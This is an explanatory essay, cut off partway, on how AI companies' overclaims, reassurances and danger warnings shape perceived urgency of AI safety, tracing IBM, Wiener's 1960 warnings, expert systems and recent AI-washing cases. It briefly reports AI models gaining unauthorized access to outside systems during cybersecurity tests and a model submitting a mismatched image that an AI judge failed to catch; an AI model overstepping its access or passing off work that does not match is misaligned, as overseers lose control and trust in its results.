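# How AI Companies' Overclaiming and Reassurance Shape the Perceived Urgency of AI Safety

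## What counts as overclaiming, reassurance and a warning

In 2025 OpenAI told the public that using its AI was like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence", which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes as an example of AI marketing. That April, OpenAI told a Georgia court that ChatGPT had not defamed a radio host, because the company's warnings that output was not factual were "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific" (Johnson, *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court*, 2025).

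AI companies describe the power and safety of their systems differently to different audiences. Some of this variation is ordinary, since an advertisement and a legal brief serve different purposes, but some of it is misleading. Because these companies supply much of what outsiders hear about AI, their statements may affect whether people treat AI risk as urgent. Four terms help separate the parts of that question.

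An *overclaim* is a statement that a system can do more, or will do it sooner, than the speaker's evidence supports. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, applies a similar standard to AI hype, a broader category that covers any claim about a system's abilities that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. One of Thais's examples is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in 2017 that the vision of self-driving cars was achievable "right now". An overclaim can later come true, because the standard is the evidence at the time. Thais also treated talk of reasoning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as largely hype. By mid-2026 the best AI systems performed at expert level across many professional domains, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Unmitigated?*, but the early enthusiasts may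 still have lacked good grounds for what they said.

A *reassurance* is a company's statement that a system is limited, controlled or low in risk, made to calm regulators, customers or the public. A reassurance can be true, and it can follow an overclaim about the same product. For example, Thais describes firms that advertise a system's predictive accuracy and then, when it causes harm, say they never intended it as a decision tool.

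A *danger claim* is a company's statement that its own system, or the technology it builds, could cause serious harm. In September 2026 OpenAI said the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). A month later Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A danger claim usually implies that the system is powerful, because a weak one could not do such damage. So some critics use the term "criti-hype" for alarm that accepts a company's inflated claims and helps to spread them.

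*Perceived urgency* is how soon and how strongly people think AI risk needs action, as shown by surveys, votes and government agendas. It describes people's views, so it can be much higher or lower than the actual risk warrants.

### The audiences and their incentives

| Audience | Can reward with | Can punish with | Claims this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Purchases | Cancellations, complaints, lawsuits | Overclaims about ability, reassurance about safety |
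| Investors | Capital, a higher share price | Selling, class actions | Overclaims in sales talk, danger claims in legal filings |
| Recruits and staff | Joining, staying | Resigning, speaking out | Claims that the work is momentous, danger claims with a promise of care |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Light rules, public contracts | Investigations, fines, bans | Reassurance; danger claims when a firm wants particular rules |
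| Courts | Dismissing a case | Damages, injunctions | Modest claims and disclaimers |
| The public | Use, tolerance, political support | Boycotts, hostile votes | Exciting claims for attention, reassurance for consent |

Investors give companies reasons both to promote AI and to be cautious about it. The Financial Times analysed a year of filings and earnings calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, in an article The Irish Times published as *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025). It found that 374 of the companies mentioned AI on calls, and 87% of the calls were wholly positive about it. The same companies were more cautious in their filings. Meta was spending billions of dollars on a team to build "superintelligence", yet had told shareholders there could be "no assurance" that AI would benefit its business.

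Much of that gap comes from the law. US-listed companies must disclose their most significant risks every year, and a false or incomplete filing can lead to enforcement, lawsuits or even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). They examined over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Exaggeration can also lead to lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported data from the consulting firm Secretariat on 51 AI-related securities class actions filed in five years. Most included allegations of AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a firm's use of AI or the abilities of its AI products.

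The disclosure duty makes Anthropic's warning to shareholders hard to interpret. A careful lawyer might include the sentence about existential risk in the prospectus whatever the founders believed. But the duty cannot be the whole explanation, because other companies under similar rules write much less. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, while the rocket and AI company SpaceX gave them 38 of more than 250. Saeri and colleagues coded the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers that were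 not publicly listed, so it provides little evidence about the firms that issue the loudest warnings. It suggests, though, that companies have a good deal of discretion over which dangers they mention.

Admitting that a product is unreliable can help an AI company in court, though it would not help sell the product. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that the judge in the Georgia case ruled for OpenAI partly because the user who received the false output had seen the disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". OpenAI had argued in its motion, quoted in a commentary from the think tank AEI, that "no reasonable person" could take the output as fact.

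On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, along with their marketing materials, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. As worded, the ban covers statements that exaggerate danger as well as those that falsely reassure, so a cautious company might say less about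 both danger and safety.

There is less evidence about recruits. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of key staff as a risk, and the founders' letter in the same document calls the company "deeply values-driven". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". It seems plausible that people who fear AI would rather work for a company that shares the fear, and that danger claims therefore help with hiring, but a resignation and a founders' letter are weak evidence for this.

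### The supposed cycle

Critics often describe these claims as a cycle. In outline it runs as follows.

1. A company overclaims what its system can do.
2. Attention and money arrive, and rivals feel pressure to match the claim.
3. The public or officials take the claim seriously and begin to worry about what so powerful a system might do.
4. The company reassures them that the system is limited or under control.
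5. The product disappoints, or an incident shows that the control was weaker than the company had said.
6. The company, or another like it, issues a new warning, and the people who hear it remember the earlier statements.

Thais offers the fullest account of why this would repeat. Researchers describe their systems in grand terms, as when the paper on the game-playing system AlphaZero called it "superhuman". Journalists, who often lack the technical background to check such claims, repeat them. Public expectations, already shaped by science fiction, rise. Funders who want quick returns then reward speed and novelty, which gives researchers a reason to exaggerate both and to play down safety and reliability. Policymakers form the same inflated view and may write misguided rules, and the funding and rules then shape the next round of research. Thais builds this argument from individual cases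 and earlier scholarship, and shows persuasively how these effects could reinforce one another, but does not measure how strongly they do.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, measured part of this cycle among non-financial companies on China's stock exchanges from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each firm's AI talk by how often its reports used AI keywords and how exaggerated an AI model judged its investor slides to be, then compared the talk with real investment such as patents and technical staff. Firms with high scores beat the market for three to six months after disclosure and fell behind it over the following six. Long-term investors, some of whom visited the companies in person, sold their shares. This supports the idea that claims attract money and then disappoint, at least among investors who had a financial reason to check. The study doesn't cover regulators,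 reassurances or safety warnings.

The fifth step combines disappointments and incidents, which would affect the public differently. After a disappointment, people learn that the company exaggerated what its product could do, which gives them a reason to dismiss the next warning. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern of hype, in which rising expectations often end in a let-down, though sometimes in a breakthrough. After an incident, people may learn that the system was too capable for the controls around it, which gives them a reason to take the next warning more seriously, and perhaps to trust the company less. Recent events look more like incidents. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines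 AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

There is also partial evidence for the last step. When the heads of AI companies issued their warnings in September 2026, people quickly asked what the companies had to gain, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). It is harder to say whether earlier statements caused that suspicion. That explanation assumes a false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to later warnings after earlier ones were not borne out.

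### When two statements really contradict each other

Two quotations that look bad side by side count as a contradiction only if the same firm made both statements, about the same system and in the same period, and the two cannot both be true.

OpenAI's two statements from 2025 do not pass. Although both came from the same firm, the lawsuit concerned output that ChatGPT produced in 2023, while the marketing line described what OpenAI was selling two years later. The statements also don't strictly contradict each other, since a friend with a doctorate can be wrong. They show only a large difference in emphasis between a sales pitch and a legal defence. Tesla's descriptions of its driver-assistance software to buyers and to regulators are a better candidate, because they concern one product over the same years.

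Pairs that fail the test usually have an innocent explanation:

- The system changed. A company can truthfully say in March that its chatbot cannot search the web and in June, after an update, that it can.
- The speaker changed their mind. Anthropic now acknowledges, Mills reports, that it used to underestimate how much computing power it would need.
- Different people spoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but that is a personal estimate and does not bind the company.
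- One statement was a forecast and the other a description. Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Ortutay reports, which is compatible with saying that the model now on sale cannot.

These explanations do not always excuse a company. A company can choose to let its chief executive frighten people while its sales staff reassure them, and the test would not count this as a contradiction because the speakers are different.

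The test also misses ambiguity, because a single ambiguous statement can mislead without contradicting another. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how speakers can benefit from a word's strong meaning and then retreat to its weak one. One of its examples is "alignment", which suggests harmony between AI and human values to the public but in technical work often means success on a narrow measure, such as training a model to match people's recorded preferences. A company that calls its model "aligned" can therefore reassure a lawmaker far more than an engineer. The paper's account does not require an intention to deceive, since the word can mislead even when the speaker sincerely means the narrow sense. Counting only strict contradictions will therefore understate how much company talk misleads people, but that is acceptable if the alternative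 is to treat every change of tone as dishonesty.

### Which way the effect runs

An inflated claim could raise or lower perceived urgency. A listener who believes it may conclude that the system is powerful and that governments should act soon. A listener who has heard many such claims may decide that these companies always exaggerate, and take both the product and the danger less seriously. Warnings of danger can divide people in the same way. In September 2026, Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, called the safety warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic "a big lie" in an interview for *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). Sharka competes with both companies, so he has an interest in the matter too.

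Reasoning about incentives cannot settle which response is more common. That requires asking people what they think before and after they hear a claim, with separate questions about how likely a catastrophe is and how much priority the risk deserves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI, which asked separately how likely a catastrophe was and whether the risk should be a global priority. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, with larger shifts among people who knew less about the subject, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend, so these figures do not carry over to the general public, and the study did not test a company's claim.

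The separation of questions does apply here, and trust in the speaker needs its own question. A person may decide that AI companies exaggerate and still want the government to step in quickly, because companies that exaggerate seem like poor guardians of a dangerous technology. So a fall in trust is not by itself evidence that people see AI safety as less urgent.

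## Early computer makers between promise and reassurance, 1946 to 1990

Exciting and calming claims about thinking machines are nearly as old as the electronic computer. The US Army unveiled ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1946. Three years later Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*, the first popular book on the subject. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM) that Berkeley expected computers to match the human brain quickly and eventually surpass it.

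Berkeley's test for thinking was easy to pass, though. A machine qualified if it handled information, moved it between its parts and could flexibly control the order of its operations. The book taught readers to build a thinking machine from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. Berkeley's "think" has the kind of double meaning that LaCroix and colleagues describe, although he seems to have sincerely believed that brains and switches differed only in complexity.

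*Time* asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and *Fortune* expected "office robots" to replace people in office work, as Ensmenger (2010) recounts in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*. IBM, which was becoming the dominant computer maker, therefore had to deal with a reputation that others had largely created. From the early 1950s it tried to reassure the public that computers would not take over.

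IBM also helped sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy in which an efficiency expert brings a computer into a broadcaster's reference library. The librarians fear for their jobs, but the machine proves unintelligent and harmless, and can be repaired with a bobby pin. Ensmenger notes that computers did not displace workers on a large scale in the 1950s and early 1960s, so the reassurance was roughly accurate for its time. But the film also mentions a second computer, in the payroll department, and never shows what happened to the clerks there.

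### IBM and its game-playing programs

While IBM was calming the public, it was showing off programs that made its computers look clever. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, had the program shown to shareholders and predicted that it would raise the share price by fifteen points. It did, according to a history of computer checkers quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, though other factors may have contributed.

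Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist, then built a program that proved geometry theorems once a user had entered the given conditions, and Alex Bernstein built one that played chess. Newspapers and magazines covered this work widely.

Accounts of what happened next rely mainly on two books, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993). NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an essay from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes McCorduck on most of the story and cites Crevier for its ending:

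1. IBM let Bernstein use an expensive new computer for chess, hoping to convince businesspeople that computers could solve problems as hard as their own.
2. Shareholders asked Watson why the company was wasting money on games.
3. Sales executives grew nervous that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy.
4. IBM ran a hard-sell campaign that portrayed the computer as a "quick moron", able to do only what people told it to do.
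5. Watson lost patience, and IBM suspended its AI projects.

The shareholders thought the programs were frivolous, while the sales executives feared that customers would take them too seriously. The "quick moron" campaign addressed only the executives' concern.

IBM's public reassurance is well documented beyond *Desk Set*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM experts say that electronic brains are no threat. Samuel (1962), who was at IBM, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*.

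The internal decision is much less certain. McCorduck worked largely from interviews with AI pioneers, and the passage that NCCU quotes cites no memo, gives no date and does not name the executive who ordered the campaign. NCCU calls histories of AI "quite cryptic" about the episode. Ensmenger also traces IBM's reassurances to the early 1950s, before Samuel's television demonstration, so the AI programs may have made the company more anxious but cannot have started its campaign. IBM did not drop AI entirely, since Samuel was still writing about it there in 1962.

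Later accounts have exaggerated the story. Rozek (2014), in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, writes that bold predictions at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, frightened customers so badly that orders for the IBM 701 computer "dried up". Rozek gives no source, and the claim is hard to believe. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, IBM sold the 701 almost entirely to government agencies and defence contractors. These buyers were less likely than others to fear a thinking machine in the office.

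The industry told people that computers were stupid but still oversold them. According to Ensmenger, many companies had concluded by the late 1960s that manufacturers, consultants and their own computer staff had promised too much. A 1968 survey found that only half of corporate users were convinced their investment had paid off. Companies kept buying computers anyway, and the number installed in the United States rose from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970. In the 2010s, IBM promoted its Watson system far more boldly than it had promoted its early computers.

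### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener (1960) argued in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that this reassuring belief led people to dismiss the dangers of machines.

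One of Wiener's main examples was IBM's own checkers work. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by measuring features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, and each w is the weight the program gives it. The most basic programs keep their weights fixed. A learning program periodically stops to review past games and calculate which weights would have best fitted the wins. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it.

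Wiener drew two worries from this. The first was that even if we might eventually understand any machine, one that acts faster than we can follow may do damage before we understand it. The second was that a machine would pursue the goal it had been given, which might only roughly match what we wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere in time, we need to be certain beforehand that the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it.

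Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

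Samuel was right that a checkers program has no will of its own, and Wiener had invited the objection by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But Samuel did not answer Wiener's better argument, which applies even to a machine without a will. The bottle factory causes harm by doing exactly what its owner asked. Samuel in effect conceded much of this point when he mentioned subsidiary intentions, because a harmful step could follow from the rules without the programmer foreseeing it.

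Much of the dispute depends on what "put in" means. Samuel had supplied the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but the program found the weights by playing. Samuel was correct if "put in" means only that the programmer's instructions caused every move. But it would reassure people worried about losing control only if it meant that the programmer knew what the machine would do, and in that sense Samuel was wrong.

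Wiener's case had weaknesses too. A factory owner would surely notice six months' worth of unsold bottles, so the example shows the danger of a badly chosen goal much better than the danger of speed. The warning about machines dominating people also went far beyond the evidence available in 1960, when programs played chess at the level of a fair amateur. Because Wiener did not say when the danger would arrive, the warning is hard to refute.

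In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them largely unjustified. Samuel also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had underestimated computers, believing they would never be much good at storing and processing information. The lack of a disaster by 1981 counts against any urgent alarm in 1960, but it is weaker evidence about the far more capable learning machines Wiener mostly had in mind.

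There is reason for caution about Samuel's refutation because he worked for IBM, which stood to lose sales if people feared computers. But there is no sign that IBM asked for it, and Samuel still held much the same view 15 years after he retired from the company in 1966, so it was probably sincere. The refutation did not settle the matter for the press. In October 1964, *Fortune* published *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which opened with humanity's old fear that its own devices might destroy it.

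### The perceptron and the US Navy

Researchers with nothing to sell to businesses made some of the boldest claims of the period. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, announced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the connections between simulated nerve cells. The US Navy funded the work. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of the laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control".

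The machine was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors designed to sort images, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt as saying it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. Rosenblatt had chosen a promising method, since neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, but a device for sorting images was poor evidence that machines would become conscious or would soon understand their surroundings unaided.

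The Navy was a sponsor, not a computer company, so a sales motive cannot explain this overclaim, but competition for grants and prestige may. Early AI produced little that businesses would buy, and Haigh argues that its researchers depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations.

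Haigh disputes a claim common in popular histories, that such promises led to a first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, between 1974 and 1980. These histories usually blame a critical report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for a British research council in 1973. But the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh, and US military funding tightened partly because Congress, during the Vietnam era, wanted to limit the military's power over universities. Meanwhile, the main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, so a few famous laboratories may have lost money while interest in the field was growing.

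### The expert-systems boom

In the 1980s companies sold AI itself, mostly as expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, turned their methods into rules and tested the rules on sample cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer found the rules responsible and asked the specialists to correct them. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who cofounded three companies, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

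There was some evidence for the promise. The computer maker DEC used XCON, a system that began with 480 rules, to turn customers' requirements into detailed specifications for its factories. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But this was one narrow task at a company with unusual technical skill, and the sellers' claims went much further. *Machinery of the Mind* describes a common refrain at the field's 1984 convention, that artificial intelligence had "finally come of age". Special computers for AI work also found a market. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) names Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. among the firms that made them.

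Feigenbaum also appealed to fear of Japan to win support. The Japanese government had launched an ambitious computing programme called the Fifth Generation, and Feigenbaum warned that the United States would fall behind without massive public investment in expert systems. This was not a claim that AI was dangerous, because his proposed remedy was more AI. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its own large programme and promoted it to Congress by promising military uses.

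Expert systems were meant to replace expensive experts, but customers often had to hire new ones to maintain the systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and the market collapsed. The cost of upkeep seems to have contributed more to the collapse than overselling did, since relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began with bold and disputed claims but became a huge business.

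In 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott warned colleagues that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He imagined a backlash so severe that nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Much of this came true by the end of the decade, although government budget cuts contributed. DARPA, for example, abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

### Did people stop worrying, or only stop paying?

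Funding for AI declined. Ted Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that AI busts have reduced research funding as well as commercial investment. Haigh found that by 2010 references to artificial intelligence in a large collection of English texts were also less than a third as common as at their 1980s peak.

It is much harder to say whether people became less worried about AI's dangers. None of these histories cites a survey that asked the public about those dangers before and after a bust. Counts of a phrase in books don't measure worry either, because they treat a sales guide and a warning about killer machines the same way. One fear could also fade while another grew, since McDermott worried about funding, many office workers about jobs, and Wiener about control.

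The AI winter after the 1980s probably reduced attention to AI risk, because fewer people were discussing AI and the products had proved unimpressive. That would have been a sensible response to weak technology, and does not necessarily mean that earlier claims had led people to dismiss warnings. The closest thing to a false-alarm effect is in a 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, where the reviewer answered the promises about the Fifth Generation by recalling a 1958 boast that machines could already "think", but he was rejecting a promise rather than a warning. The best-known warning of the period came from Wiener, an academic, while IBM played the danger down, so these decades provide almost no evidence about how people react when a company's own warnings fail to come true.

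## How capability claims are inflated for customers and investors

IBM had once called its computers quick morons, but it spent much of the 2010s selling one of them, Watson, as an adviser to cancer doctors. Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon began promoting it for medicine. The win was little evidence that Watson could do this new job, because a quiz clue has one short answer that somebody has usually written down already, while an oncologist works from incomplete records and chooses among treatments on which good specialists may disagree.

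MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on an advisory system built with IBM's Watson, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved the project without putting it into clinical use. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology. Doctors had trained that system mainly on hypothetical patients. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

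An overclaim is hard to catch when the company can point to a real achievement in another field. Companies have also staged demonstrations, advertised unfinished features, hidden the human labour behind their products, and quoted test scores as though they measured performance on real work.

### Demonstrations and unfinished features

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw without delay. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. It disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it mentioned the stills and typed prompts only in a separate blog post. Gemini did produce the answers, so Google mainly exaggerated how quickly and easily it did so.

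Google took its Gemini video off YouTube after questions arose about how it portrayed the model's speed and performance. Jacobs reports in *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* that the video now appears mainly on a company blog that explains the limits of what it shows. The case was one of several involving the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's own review body. In *AI Washing and the Law*, NAD attorney Protzmann writes that a demonstration can exaggerate a product's abilities even when nobody in it says anything false.

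Apple mainly overstated how soon its AI features would be available. Its website described a set of them as "available now" while many were still in development, and NAD found that the small print did not make this clear enough. Apple released most of them through software updates from late 2024 onwards. It also withdrew an advertisement for a new feature of its voice assistant, Siri. Apple had still not delivered that feature when Jacobs wrote, so customers who had bought a phone for it were still without it.

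Samsung advertised a refrigerator that "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge". Its camera could identify 33 foods, and only if they were clearly visible. Samsung dropped the line before the National Advertising Division (NAD) reached a formal decision. Microsoft said the chat feature of its Copilot assistant worked "seamlessly across all your data", which NAD thought might lead buyers to expect finished documents without any manual work. Microsoft disagreed with some of the findings but changed its wording.

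NAD's recommendations are voluntary, and none of these four companies paid it a fine. But all four changed their advertising, which suggests that voluntary review can lead a company to correct a specific claim about a product.

### Hidden human workers

Some companies have sold human labour as automation. Presto Automation supplied restaurants with a voice system that took drive-through orders, and told investors that the system removed the need for human order-takers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence.

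That April, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to use AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that its true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines had been filling in the orders.

The dispute over Innodata, a data engineering company, is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which investors say Innodata posed as an AI company while mostly providing cheap offshore labour to label data for real ones. They also say it cut research spending while advertising its AI expertise. Innodata replies that investors knew about its large overseas workforce. Labelling data by hand is an ordinary part of building AI,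 so the case depends on what Innodata led investors to believe about its own software.

### Test scores and real work

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 and said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, a researcher with legal training, later pointed out that this ranking relied on a February sitting, which attracts many people who have failed before. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays when compared only with people who passed. OpenAI's comparison with test takers made it easy to conclude that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, though the company didn't strictly claim this and said in the same announcement that the model was less capable than people in many real situations.

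A benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI systems, differs from a job in several ways. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often build benchmarks to compare new systems with old ones, and restrict them to tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a system specifically to do well on a benchmark.

Grading methods can also inflate results. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from real freelance projects such as floor plans and advertising videos, relies on people to decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. Its makers tried replacing them with an AI judge tuned to agree with human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge gave OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In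 one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge had to open the 3D file, which the AI judge could not do reliably. A company that graded its products this way could unintentionally overstate their success rate nearly threefold.

Microsoft based its advertised productivity gains from Copilot on surveys that asked users how productive they felt. After the National Advertising Division objected, Microsoft began stating in its ads that the figures reflected users' perceptions.

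### The line between puffery and a factual claim

US law does not punish puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Courts ask whether a statement is specific enough for someone to check. Bloomberg Government reports that in a lawsuit against Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to judge borrowers, a federal court in Ohio dismissed the phrase "fairly magical thing," used to describe the company's model, as loose optimism. But the court held that investors could sue over the claims that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores and could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy.

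The legal distinction between vague praise and measurable claims makes sense for buyers, who can compare default rates but can't test whether a product is magical. But it also encourages companies to be vague. An executive who calls a product revolutionary takes less legal risk than one who says it makes 12% fewer errors, even though the second claim is much more useful to a customer and easier to correct if it is wrong.

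Innodata has used the same defence for the phrase "state-of-the-art". This phrase is harder to classify because engineers use it to mean that a system equals the best published results, while in advertising it may mean almost nothing. LaCroix and colleagues describe similar double meanings, but here a judge may have to choose one.

A 1995 US law generally bars investors from suing a listed company over a prediction if the company attached meaningful warnings to it, or if the investors cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. Company leaders can therefore make much bolder claims about next year's AI than about the product now on sale.

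### Enforcement against AI washing

The SEC brought its first well-known AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use clients' personal data in AI models that picked investments, but the SEC found that it had not. Global Predictions had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor". Regulators alleged that the firms could not substantiate what they advertised (Weiner, 2026, *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*). The firms settled for a combined $400,000.

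In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against Ascend Ecom, which had promised large profits from online shops run with AI. Jacobs reports that the proposed order would bar its founders from similar businesses and impose steep financial penalties. Another was against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

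The FTC kept bringing such cases under the next administration. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing, little better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado's model had been built to classify academic writing. As with Watson, though on a smaller scale, a company had used performance in one field to sell a product for others.

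These government cases were against small companies and involved modest sums. Private lawsuits can cost far more. Secretariat counted 51 AI-related securities class actions over five years. These are allegations, and many may fail, but an accusation alone can be expensive. Innodata's shares fell 30% after a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price drops, accused it of exaggerating AI's role in its business.

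Weiner, who heads a law firm's North American securities litigation practice, sees the disputes changing. Early cases tended to be about whether the advertised AI existed. Newer ones are often about whether AI that does exist improves profits or gives the company a real advantage over competitors. This is harder for a court to decide, because a model can work and still be commercially useless.

Investors also sue companies for saying too little about AI. In cases that Bloomberg Government describes, investors allege that the software firm Sprinklr concealed how far its AI expansion was draining staff from its main business, and that Reddit failed to disclose how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI-written search answers. Besides encouraging modesty about AI, the threat of litigation can therefore push a company to acknowledge how powerful another company's AI is, as in Reddit's case.

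Fifty-one lawsuits in five years is few compared with the 374 large US companies that mentioned AI on earnings calls in a single year. Most of those companies were probably not lying, but an executive could reasonably expect a slightly inflated claim to go unpunished, especially if it was vague.

### What company leaders predicted

Predictions should be treated separately because nobody can check them when they are made. A wrong date alone does not make a prediction an overclaim, but a leader's record can help listeners decide how much to adjust that leader's next prediction.

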